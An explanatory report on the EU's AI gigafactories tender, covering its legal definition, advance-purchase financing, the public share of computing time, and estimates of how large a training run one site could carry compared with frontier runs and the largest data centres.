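# EU AI gigafactories: public money, commercial frontier training and the limits of "research compute"

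## What are the AI gigafactories, and what came before them?

AI gigafactories are very large computing centres for artificial intelligence that the European Union wants private consortia to build and run on its territory. Public bodies would support them by buying part of their computing time in advance. The EU opened a tender for up to seven such centres on 30 July 2026. By 6 December 2026 it had selected none, and the first could open around mid-2028. The plan grew out of a network of public supercomputers used mainly by scientists.

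### Chips, training and FLOP

AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic AI uses, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. Newer chips are much faster than older ones, so planners often count in H100-equivalents. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, counts as one, and a newer chip counts as several.

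Developers train a model by feeding it a huge body of text, images or other data, while an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. A large training run uses thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A single answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a popular model answers millions of people a day, so inference can also require a large data centre.

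The usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total depends on how many chips take part, how fast they are, how much of that speed they reach in practice and how long they run. The same 10,000 chips can finish a small run in a day or one about ninety times as large in three months. (Supercomputer rankings measure something else, namely speed. An "exascale" machine performs at least a billion billion operations per second.)

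Frontier training means training a general-purpose model with close to as much computing as the largest runs known at the time. That amount grows quickly, so a centre sized for frontier training in 2025 could be too small by the time it opens.

### From supercomputers to AI Factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU, or EuroHPC) is the EU body in charge of the tender. Through it, the EU and participating countries pool money to buy supercomputers and share the time on them. Its current legal basis is a 2021 Council regulation, which replaced one from 2018. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists 12 supercomputers as already deployed, including JUPITER in Germany, Europe's first exascale system. That count may be slightly too high, because it includes Alice Recoque in France, which EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC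 supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) does not expect until 2027. JUPITER is running, and in November 2026 it ranked among the world's ten most powerful systems.

Researchers, companies and public bodies get time on these machines by applying through access calls. For most of EuroHPC's existence, the typical user was a research group running simulations, such as of the climate or a protein.

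The Commission presented a package of AI measures in January 2024, and in June the Council amended the 2021 regulation to extend EuroHPC's mandate to buying, upgrading and operating "AI Factories". An AI Factory is a supercomputing centre with AI hardware and staff who help users apply it. EuroHPC picked the first seven consortia on 10 December 2024 (EUbusiness, *EU selects 7 consortia to set up AI factories*, 2024). There are now 19 factories, along with 13 "antennas", smaller national outposts linked to a factory. On its *AI Factories* page, EuroHPC JU advertises free computing power and support to small firms and start-ups.

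So public computing in Europe had already opened to business before anyone proposed a gigafactory, but its scale had changed less. When the Commission later asked for new powers, it put the best AI Factories at up to 25,000 advanced processors each and concluded that they could produce only mid-range models, according to the version of its proposal circulated by the Council of the European Union.

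### From InvestAI to the tender

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. They were part of InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, including a €20 billion fund for the gigafactories. The fund was to finance four sites, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). Each would hold around 100,000 latest-generation chips, about four times as many as the AI Factories then under construction.

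When von der Leyen launched the scheme, she compared it to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. The comparison is imperfect because CERN has no shareholders and does not sell beam time to the highest bidder, whereas the same announcement described a public-private partnership and a fund whose shares would carry different levels of risk and return.

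On 9 April 2025 the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, a broad programme for European AI centred on computing infrastructure. The same day it invited expressions of interest in building gigafactories (EuroHPC JU, *AI Gigafactories Consultations*). By the 20 June deadline it had received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. The respondents expected to buy at least three million GPUs in total (European Commission, *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories*, 2025).

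The submissions were not binding, and the Commission wrote that they were not formal applications. Three million GPUs across 76 proposals averages about 40,000 each, well short of the 100,000 announced in Paris. However, three million was a minimum, and a few proposals may be much larger than the rest.

The Commission planned the official call for the last quarter of 2025. That date slipped, at least partly because EuroHPC had the legal power to buy supercomputers for AI Factories but not to support gigafactories. The Commission proposed an amendment in July 2025. While negotiating it, the member states also clarified how governments could put unspent money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund into gigafactories, according to a progress note by the Council of the European Union (2025). In December the Commission and the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, signed a memorandum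 on financing the sites. By then the plan was for five sites, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality*.

The Council adopted the amendment, Regulation 2026/150, on 16 January 2026, and it took effect four days later. Under the amendment, EuroHPC and the participating states would choose gigafactories through a joint procurement.

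More months passed without a call. In June 2026 The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reported that about 10 companies were still interested, down from 70, and that at least two consortia were having second thoughts. Some of the fall is probably harmless, since companies that answered a free survey separately may since have joined forces, but the consortia's second thoughts are more worrying.

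The tender came out on 30 July 2026 for seven sites. The Commission had raised the number from five after strong interest from EU countries, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU aims for seven AI gigafactories with €10 billion plan*. That interest came from governments that would like to host a site, not from companies willing to pay for one. Eighteen member states had signed the joint procurement agreement by then, according to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) on the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU information site. The headline sum was €30 billion, a third of it public, but Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) put the firm EU commitment so far at about €1 billion.

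The tender covers up to four medium-sized gigafactories (Lot 1) and up to three larger ones (Lot 2). EuroHPC's description of the gigafactories had also become somewhat less like CERN. The July release called them "advanced industrial AI facilities", led by industry, that would provide frontier training, fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) and inference as services.

Bids were due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC has moved that date twice:

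- In October it moved to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids. This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because the report appeared three weeks before the original deadline, and bidders for a contract of this size have little reason to file early.
- On 5 November EuroHPC moved the date for Lot 1 alone, to 4 February 2027. The official reason, in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), was to let all member states finish their national budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Lot 2 kept its December date.

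After the second delay, Jan Kavalírek, who handles regulation for the gigafactory project at České Radiokomunikace, a would-be Czech bidder, told Sedlák in *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional.

EuroHPC does not appear to have published the number of bids it received for Lot 2 by 3 December, or the bidders' names. Earlier filings don't indicate the number either, because the November notice voided every draft and submitted tender then in the system, for technical reasons, and bidders had to file again. Five firms, including Nokia, presented a joint Nordic-Baltic bid in mid-November (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*), but this does not prove that they filed it.

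In July, EuroHPC planned to select the winners in early 2027 and have the centres operating within 18 months, which is the basis for the mid-2028 date in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). Lot 1 bids are now not due until February, so the medium-sized sites will probably start operating after mid-2028.

### The legal definition

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) defines an AI gigafactory, in a new Article 2(3c), as a state-of-the-art, large-scale facility able to support the full lifecycle of "very large AI models and applications", from development to large-scale inference. The facility must combine AI-optimised computing capacity with a data centre, secure cloud access for users and specialised support services, and its energy and water supply must be environmentally sustainable.

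The legal definition of a gigafactory has included inference from the start, so by law a gigafactory is a place to run AI products for large numbers of users as well as to develop them. The definition does not include research. A separate article on EuroHPC's activities lists researchers among the intended users, along with entrepreneurs, industry and the public sector, but a facility could meet the definition without ever hosting a scientific project.

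The definition also contains no number. The law addresses scale only in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its reasons and guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own. According to Recital 4, even the most advanced AI Factories will be capable of developing "mainly middle-range AI models". According to Recital 6, the next generation of frontier models is expected to need facilities with at least three to four times as many of the most advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factories have now.

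EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) turn that ratio into minimum sizes. They take JUPITER, at around 24,000 H100-equivalents, as the most powerful AI Factory. A medium-sized gigafactory must have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents and a larger one 100,000, roughly three and four times JUPITER's capacity. An H100-equivalent is a unit of performance, so a centre with newer chips would need far fewer chips than these figures suggest.

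A gigafactory qualifies by being several times larger than JUPITER, a European supercomputer, regardless of what the leading AI companies are using by then, and neither recital gives a figure in FLOP for "middle-range" or "frontier". The recitals therefore cannot show that a gigafactory will be able to train a frontier model in 2028. They do show that the Council changed EuroHPC's mandate because it judged the existing public machines too small for frontier models and wanted the money to buy Europe facilities that were large enough.

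This matters for any rule that is more lenient towards public computing. For example, a government might require operators of large AI computing centres to report big training runs, but exempt public research facilities. The exemption would rest on the reasonable presumptions that the machines are too small to train a frontier model, that a review panel has read a description of each project, and that the users are mostly scientists who publish their results. Computing that meets these conditions might be called "low-risk research compute", though the term has no legal standing. A clear example is a university group using an older EuroHPC machine for a few weeks.

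An exemption for "public" or "EuroHPC" computing could easily cover a gigafactory, which would come from the same institution, receive public money and have researchers among its users. But its legal purpose is to handle very large models, a private consortium will run it, and much of its computing time will go to paying customers whose projects no scientific panel has to review.

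## Who pays for a gigafactory, and how much computing does the public get?

Private investors have to finance building a gigafactory, while the EU and the participating states pay for computing time once the site is running. For the larger type of site, the firm public commitment is at most €400 million over five years, which would probably buy about a tenth of the computing in the site's first phase.

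### Building aid or advance purchase

Under Article 12b(5) of the regulation that the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026, the EU can support a gigafactory either by helping to pay for the computing equipment or by committing in advance to buy computing time at an agreed price. In both cases the EU can pay no more than 17% of the equipment's cost, and one or more participating states must at least match its contribution. The consortium covers the rest of the investment and all the running costs.

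If the EU helped buy the equipment, EuroHPC would own the corresponding part of the machine for at least five years. If the consortium later took over that part, the EU would receive the part's remaining value as extra computing time. With an advance purchase, the EU has a contract for at least five years but owns none of the machine.

EuroHPC JU gradually settled on buying computing time in advance. In draft slides from 2025, it put grants first, at up to 35% of the equipment cost from the EU and states together, and listed purchased time as another option. In a question-and-answer note issued before the tender, it left the choice to the bidders. In the July 2026 tender, it offers only the advance purchase, which it calls an "off-take model".

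The tender puts more of the risk on the consortium than a grant would. A grant would have been paid at the start, and the public would have lost money if the site ran late or never opened. Under the tender, payments begin only when the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, at most 18 months after signature, and they continue for five years. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a preliminary briefing for bidders, described quarterly payments for services already delivered. The private partners must therefore finance the site upfront, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out, though part of their later revenue is guaranteed.

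Money paid later is also worth less to a builder. For a consortium that pays 8% a year for its capital (an assumed figure), €400 million in equal quarterly payments is worth only about €330 million on opening day. The earlier EuroHPC JU note would have made up for this by adding the project's cost of capital to the value of the purchase. The tender does not appear to do this, since it caps the purchase cost itself at 17% of the equipment cost.

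The €10 billion of public money in the €30 billion headline figure is future income for the operators, who have to fund construction from other sources. Some of the construction money may still come from public lenders. The tender expects financing plans to count on the European Investment Bank and InvestAI, and national promotional banks may invest in a consortium.

AI Factories work differently because EuroHPC buys the machine. For the Dutch AI Factory, for example, EuroHPC JU sought a single contractor to deliver, install and maintain a supercomputer that EuroHPC would acquire. The 19 AI Factories represent €2.6 billion of investment, an average of roughly €140 million each, according to EuroHPC JU's June briefing. The tender estimates that one gigafactory costs €4–5 billion or more and gives that cost as the reason for a mainly industrial model. An AI Factory can grow into a gigafactory,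 but the public money it has already received then counts towards the limits.

### The sums, the cap and the matching duty

The tender sets these sums for each site:

| | Medium site (Lot 1) | Large site (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites sought | 4 | 3 |
| Phase 1: minimum size in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Phase 1: EU money | €100 million | €200 million |
| Phase 2: minimum total size in H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
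| Phase 2: further EU money | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Both phases, with equal state money | up to €1 billion | up to €2 billion |

The EU's share for all seven sites is €1 billion in phase 1 and up to €4 billion in phase 2. The states match these amounts, which brings the maximum total to the headline figure of €10 billion.

These amounts are ceilings, because the 17% cap applies separately in each phase and EuroHPC pays whichever figure is lower. The cap covers only computing equipment. In its earlier note, EuroHPC JU included processors, memory, storage, networking, software, and racks with their cooling and power systems, but excluded the building and general site utilities.

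To receive the full €200 million in phase 1, a large site needs equipment worth nearly €1.2 billion. At the minimum size of 40,000 H100-equivalents, that is about €29,000 for each one, and the newest chips may well cost less than that for the same performance. EuroHPC JU counts one chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system as 7.26 H100s, so about 5,500 of them would meet the minimum. If each cost €100,000 including its share of the network and storage (an illustrative figure), the equipment would cost about €550 million and the EU could pay only €94 million. At that price, a consortium would have to build well beyond the minimum to receive the full sum.

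The cap could matter even more later. For the EU to contribute €1 billion over both phases, a gigafactory would need €5.9 billion of equipment, which is more than EuroHPC's lower-end estimate for an entire gigafactory, including the building.

The requirement to match EU funding gives national governments a lot of influence over where sites can go. EuroHPC will only evaluate a bid if the host state has formally committed money. Several states can split the contribution. In the tender's example, one pays €120 million and another €80 million to match the EU's €200 million. If states offer more than the EU does, EuroHPC reduces their contributions to the matching amount, unless they want to buy extra computing time, in which case the purchase must comply with the EU's State aid rules. A state owes nothing if no site on its territory wins, but it can still buy computing time at the winning sites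 on the same terms.

However, the states do not choose the winners. EuroHPC JU explained in its earlier note that they would have no role in the evaluation, partly so that the selection could not be attributed to any one state. This matters because support counts as State aid only if a state is responsible for it.

Agence Europe reports that the procurement agreement covers 18 states, and that those backing medium-sized sites include the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland. The full list in w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment* also includes Germany, Italy and Spain, but not the Netherlands, even though it has an AI Factory.

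National budgets also delayed Lot 1. The regulation requires states to commit before the call opens, but EuroHPC let them give provisional figures first and firm ones six weeks before the deadline. If that rule still holds, states backing medium-sized sites have until about 24 December 2026 to give firm figures.

### What depends on the next EU budget

Only the €1 billion for phase 1 comes from the EU's current seven-year budget, which ends in 2027. According to EuroHPC JU, the other €4 billion depends on the adoption of the 2028–2034 budget and its funding programmes, the creation of a successor to EuroHPC, and annual decisions to release the money. Each consortium must also have met its contractual targets by then. The states' phase 2 contributions are equally provisional.

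Bidders have to submit a binding roadmap to full size, but the deadline for expanding is 12 months after the new funds become available and phase 2 formally begins. The duty to expand therefore seems to depend on the money arriving. Without it, a consortium could still expand with private capital or stay at its existing size. A medium-sized site that did not expand would have about 25,000 H100-equivalents, hardly more than JUPITER. The committed public money does not pay for the increase in scale that was the reason for building gigafactories.

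### Who controls the site

The consortium builds and runs the gigafactory. It can be a group of organisations bound by an agreement or a new company set up for the purpose, which EuroHPC prefers. Members may come from EuroHPC's participating states, countries associated with the main EU research and digital programmes, any OECD country and a few other partners, so American companies can join. A chip supplier can also be a member, but the regulation then requires stronger conflict-of-interest safeguards, since the supplier might be selling to a consortium it partly owns.

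Two roles carry stricter conditions:

- The **coordinator** represents the consortium and leads the project. It must be a legal entity established in the EU and controlled by EU entities or citizens. EuroHPC JU defines control broadly, so that special voting rights, board seats and commercial or financial ties can count as well as majority ownership.
- The **hosting entity** operates the site. The regulation requires it to be established in a member state but does not include an ownership test in its definition. Under the tender, qualified staff of the hosting entity or the coordinator must carry out critical operations inside the EU.

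When the consortium is a new company, the coordinator can be the company itself or one of its shareholders. A company with mostly foreign capital could apparently qualify, as long as a European shareholder acted as coordinator and had real power to lead. It is hard to tell how strictly EuroHPC will apply that condition until it has assessed a bid.

Public bodies have a much smaller role. EuroHPC JU describes them as a "strategic anchor customer", a large buyer whose early commitment makes the project safer for investors. The purchase itself gives the public no shares in the company. A public governance body must approve certain foreign access agreements and major changes in ownership or purpose, but the regulation leaves management and daily operations to the consortium.

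### What the public money buys

The public share of a site's computing is the number of hours the public buys divided by the number of hours the site can supply:

public share = public money ÷ (price per hour × number of H100-equivalents × hours in the period)

At an assumed price of €2 per H100-equivalent hour, the €400 million that the EU and the states together spend on phase 1 of a large gigafactory buys 200 million hours. Its 40,000 H100-equivalents can supply 1.75 billion hours over five years (about 43,800 hours each), so the public share is about 11%. That equals about 4,600 H100-equivalents working for the public around the clock. If the EU and the states paid the same amount, each would get half of the public share. For a medium-sized site, with €200 million of public money and 25,000 H100-equivalents, the public share is about 9%.

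The price makes a large difference:

| Price per H100-equivalent hour | Hours bought with €400 million | Public share of a large site, phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| €1.00 | 400 million | 23% |
| €1.50 | 267 million | 15% |
| €2.00 | 200 million | 11% |
| €3.00 | 133 million | 8% |

The winning prices are not yet known. The closest guide is two worked examples in the specifications, which EuroHPC JU uses to explain its scoring and does not present as a price forecast. They cover two kinds of service that the public will buy: a managed platform for developing models, and ready-made AI models and tools. A large site's first contract gives 60% of the time to the platform and 40% to the ready-made services, while a medium-sized site's splits it equally. In one example, a chip 25% faster than the reference chip costs €2.50 an hour for the platform and €3.50 for the ready-made services. If the reference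 chip is an H100, that comes to €2.32 per H100-equivalent hour at a large site. The other example comes to about €1.95. The public share would be just under 10% at the first price and just under 12% at the second.

Actual bids could be lower. EuroHPC expects steep discounts in return for its long commitment, and newer chips usually do more work per euro. EuroHPC counts one chip in Nvidia's GB300 system as 4.55 H100s, so an hour on that chip would cost €9.10 at €2 per H100-equivalent hour. If a bidder charged €5 instead, the price per H100-equivalent hour would fall to €1.10, and the public share would rise to about 21%, provided the public still spent the full €400 million. It might spend less, because cheaper equipment also reduces the amount in euros allowed under the 17% cap.

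The EU and the states can each pay up to 17%, but the public gets less than 34% of the computing time because the money is an advance purchase of hours. The price of those hours covers not only the equipment but also electricity, staff, the building, software, interest, unsold hours and profit. If the money had been building aid, the share might have been 34%, because the regulation makes access time directly proportional to each party's contribution to the equipment.

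In the same example, if €400 million is 34% of the equipment cost, the equipment costs €1.18 billion, or €0.67 for each of the 1.75 billion hours. The public would get 34% of the hours only if the consortium sold time at €0.67, which would recover the cost of the equipment and nothing else. At €2, about three times that price, the public would get about 11%. A consortium that means to make a profit will therefore leave the public with clearly less than 34%, whatever the chips cost.

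The public's share of the computing also shrinks as a site gets larger, because public funding is capped. If a large gigafactory opened with 70,000 H100-equivalents, the most that earns extra points in the phase 1 scoring, the public would get about 6.5% at €2 an hour.

Phase 2 could raise the public share. If a large site received the full €2 billion and charged €2 an hour, the public would get 1 billion hours. That is about 23% of five years' capacity at 100,000 H100-equivalents. For a medium-sized site at its minimum, the share is 15%. These figures are optimistic. The cap would allow €2 billion for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents only if the equipment cost about €59,000 per H100-equivalent, twice the phase 1 threshold. A consortium would more likely qualify for that amount by building a bigger site, which would reduce the public share.

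In the phase 2 contracts, a formula will link 80% of the price to cloud rental rates for three leading chips and to an inflation index, and fix the other 20%. If rental rates halved and the inflation index stayed flat, the public price would fall by 40%. In phase 1, buyers agree a price at the start and pay it for five years, so by the end they could be paying well above the market for ageing chips.

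According to EuroHPC JU's June briefing, public buyers may resell their hours as well as allocate them to users. They have less say over when the hours are available. The consortium schedules public work alongside other customers' work, and if a public buyer needs a large part of the site at once, such as to train a very large model, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide it.

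## How large a training run could one gigafactory carry?

At its minimum full size, a large gigafactory could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months if it did nothing else. That is somewhat less than the largest publicly estimated run, which dates from 2025, and probably less than 2% of the largest runs in 2028, when the first gigafactories should open. The 3 × 10²⁶ figure could be off by a factor of about two in either direction, mostly because of the unit EuroHPC uses to count chips.

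### What EuroHPC counts

The index that EuroHPC JU uses to convert chips into H100-equivalents scores Google's TPU v7 at 3.34, AMD's MI455X at 6.80 and Nvidia's Vera Rubin at 7.26. A consortium that buys Vera Rubin therefore needs about 13,800 chips to reach 100,000 equivalents.

| Minimum size | H100-equivalents | Vera Rubin chips (7.26) | GB300 chips (4.55) | GB200 chips (3.44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
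| Medium site, phase 1 | 25,000 | 3,400 | 5,500 | 7,300 |
| Large site, phase 1 | 40,000 | 5,500 | 8,800 | 11,600 |
| Medium site, full size | 75,000 | 10,300 | 16,500 | 21,800 |
| Large site, full size | 100,000 | 13,800 | 22,000 | 29,100 |

JUPITER's chips are from the same generation as the H100, so its about 24,000 H100 equivalents are also about 24,000 physical chips. A large gigafactory built with Vera Rubin would have four times JUPITER's performance with just over half as many chips.

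The target is therefore much easier to reach than the 100,000 latest-generation chips per site announced in February 2025. It is still 100,000, but it is now measured in H100-equivalents, and the H100 is a much older chip. On the tender's index, 100,000 GB200 chips, then Nvidia's newest, would be 344,000 H100-equivalents, and 100,000 Vera Rubin chips would be 726,000.

The index works as follows. Chips can calculate with numbers stored in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less precise. For each format, the tender's formula combines two speeds:

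P = 1 ÷ (1/M + 1/C)

C is the number of operations per second the chip can perform in that format. M is the number its memory could keep supplied with data, estimated by a fixed rule of thumb. P is always lower than both and depends more on the smaller one. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, C is about 990 trillion and M about 840 trillion, so P is about 450 trillion.

The formula then weights the results by 5% for 32-bit formats, 35% for 16-bit, 37.5% for 8-bit and 22.5% for 4-bit, and adds them up. A chip's score is its total divided by the H100's, which is about 501 trillion.

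At least one of the listed scores looks odd. Nvidia's B300 chip scores 3.02 on its own but 4.55 in the GB300 system, which uses the same chip. The older B200 gains only about 8% in its corresponding system. The formula is based only on a chip's arithmetic and memory, so it is hard to see where the extra 50% comes from. At the lower score, a site would need about 33,000 of these chips, rather than 22,000, to reach 100,000 equivalents.

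### From chips to FLOP

The factors that determine the size of a training run multiply together:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- Each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic.
- Utilisation, the part of the top speed that a run reaches in practice, is 40%, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.
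- Every chip works on the same run, at one site, for 90 days. This is a fairly short run by the standards of Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an older forecast from a research institute that tracks AI computing, which allowed for two to nine months.

With 100,000 equivalents, that comes to 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day.

| | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | FLOP in 90 days |
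|---|---|---|---|
| Public share of a large site, phase 1 | 4,600 | 63 days | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 12 days | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Medium site, phase 1 | 25,000 | 12 days | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Large site, phase 1 | 40,000 | 7 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Medium site, full size | 75,000 | 4 days | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Large site, full size | 100,000 | 3 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The table uses 10²⁵ FLOP as a yardstick because EU law imposes extra duties on the providers of models trained with more than that. The threshold is also about half the compute OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

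The row for the public share assumes that public bodies use their hours evenly over five years. They could carry out much larger training runs by using the hours in bursts. In the earlier example of a large site at €2 an hour, the public gets 40 million hours a year, 60% of them on the platform for developing models. If the operator let a public body use a year of those platform hours in one block, on all 40,000 equivalents, it could complete a run of about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 25 days. That is more than GPT-4 needed, but the operator does not have to guarantee such a block.

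Some large gigafactories may not be able to use all their chips for one run. A consortium can meet the minimum of 100,000 equivalents by combining several sites, as long as one has at least 75,000. Training one model across distant sites is possible, but Epoch AI describes it as uncommon and says it has so far been demonstrated only below frontier scale. A split gigafactory whose largest site has 75,000 equivalents might therefore manage a run of about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, the same as a medium gigafactory.

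### Why the index is a rough guide to training speed

Developers mostly train large models in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, yet more than a fifth of the index depends on 4-bit arithmetic. The H100 has no 4-bit mode for this kind of work, so it scores zero on that part. Newer chips have one, which raises their score even if a developer never trains with it.

A site's size in H100-equivalents depends heavily on how they are calculated. The tender counts each GB200 chip as 3.44 equivalents and each GB300 chip as 4.55. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), an entry on a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, compares chips only by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. It counts 110,000 GB200 chips as 278,000 equivalents and the same number of GB300 chips as another 278,000, or about 2.5 per chip for both. A site that reached 100,000 equivalents in the tender with GB300 chips would have only about 55,000 by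 Epoch AI's count.

Vera Rubin is a more likely choice for a site that opens in 2028, and there the error can go either way. By Nvidia's specifications, one of its chips is about four times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and almost nine times as fast in 8-bit. The score of 7.26 lies between the two. With the real speeds in place of the index, and the other assumptions unchanged, a site of 100,000 equivalents could do this much in 90 days:

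| | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Vera Rubin | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The 8-bit figures are probably too high. Faster arithmetic makes it harder to keep the chips supplied with data, so utilisation would tend to fall below 40%.

The index also leaves out the network between the chips, which can slow down a run on thousands of them. A Rubin chip scores 7.27 alone and 7.26 in a rack with 71 others, so the fast links inside the rack don't raise its score. EuroHPC assesses the network separately, as part of a bid's technical quality, but a better network would not increase a site's count of H100-equivalents.

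### Is that frontier-scale?

Press coverage repeated EuroHPC's promise of frontier training. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, for example, described infrastructure for "advanced frontier AI models". That description would have fit a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, but it is no longer accurate and will be even less so when the gigafactories open.

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A full-size large gigafactory could match that in a little under five months.

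However, Grok 4 is almost certainly no longer the record. Epoch AI's database can only rank models with enough public information to estimate their training compute. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as a probable example. This is one commentator's estimate, but it is lower than the trend suggests. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would have brought the record to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. Even the lower figure would keep a full-size large gigafactory busy for just over a year.

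For 2028, the same post forecasts about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, while three years of fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would give about 6 × 10²⁸. A large gigafactory will probably still be in phase 1 then, when it could perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or 0.6% of the lower figure. Even at full size, it would need about 16 years to complete a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

These forecasts may be too high. On the assumptions used here, a 90-day run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take about 6.4 million H100s, more than any single site now planned would have, though 8-bit training might halve that number. But growth would have to slow a great deal for a gigafactory to match the record. If the record had only doubled each year since Grok 4, it would be 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2028, 13 times what a full-size large gigafactory could do in 90 days.

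### The largest data centres

The growth of data centres supports much the same conclusion and depends less on guesses about secret training runs, because Epoch AI can estimate a site's size from satellite images, permits and company filings. When von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI was xAI's Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. It doubled to 200,000 that month. The size of the largest known site has since doubled about every seven months.

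The table compares a gigafactory with sites in Epoch AI's current data and projections. All figures use Epoch AI's 8-bit unit. In that unit, 100,000 of the tender's equivalents come to about 55,000 if the site uses GB300 chips and about 120,000 if it uses Vera Rubin chips.

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | late 2026 | 1,475,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | late 2026 | 1,019,000 |
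| Start Campus, Sines, Portugal | September 2027, projected | 470,000 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | November 2027, projected | 3,500,000 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | January 2028, projected | 3,700,000 |
| Large gigafactory at its minimum full size | probably 2029 or later | 55,000–120,000 |

A large gigafactory would have 4–8% of the computing capacity that Colossus 2 has today, and at most about 3% of Hyperion's. Construction delays could push the projected dates back, but even with a year's delay, Hyperion would be finished around the time the first gigafactories reach full size.

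The site in Portugal is especially relevant because the gigafactory programme is meant to give Europe frontier computing. Microsoft uses the site through the cloud company Nscale. If it grows as Epoch AI projects, it will have at least four times the minimum capacity of a large gigafactory, perhaps a year or more before a gigafactory reaches that minimum. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is closer in size to a large gigafactory. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 81,000 equivalents now and 141,000 by early 2028.

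These comparisons are limited because a data centre's size sets only an upper limit on its training runs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that operators can divide a site among many jobs and users. The largest run in 2028 may therefore use only part of Hyperion. The same applies to a gigafactory, probably more strongly, since it has to serve many customers.

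### Could gigafactories be larger than the minimum?

Consortia have reasons to exceed the minimum sizes. Bids for large sites earn extra points for capacity up to 200,000 equivalents, which is enough for about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The French consortium AION aims for the equivalent of 288,000 H100s and 200 megawatts (MW) of power, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. If AION counts equivalents the way the tender does, its site could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time.

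The tender's power requirement also suggests room for more chips. A full-size large gigafactory needs at least 150 MW for its computing equipment, unless the bidder can justify less. For phase 1, EuroHPC expects 40,000 equivalents to need 20–50 MW. At that rate, 150 MW would power 120,000 to 300,000 equivalents.

Even 300,000 chips would fall far short of the frontier in 2028. A 90-day run on them would reach about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than 5% of the lower forecast. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to be complete in 2028, is planned for 2,263 MW, 15 times the gigafactory minimum.

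### Good models from smaller runs

A developer does not always need the largest run to make a leading model. OpenAI trained its flagship GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*. Training methods also improve, so a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028 should produce a better model than one of the same size did in 2025.

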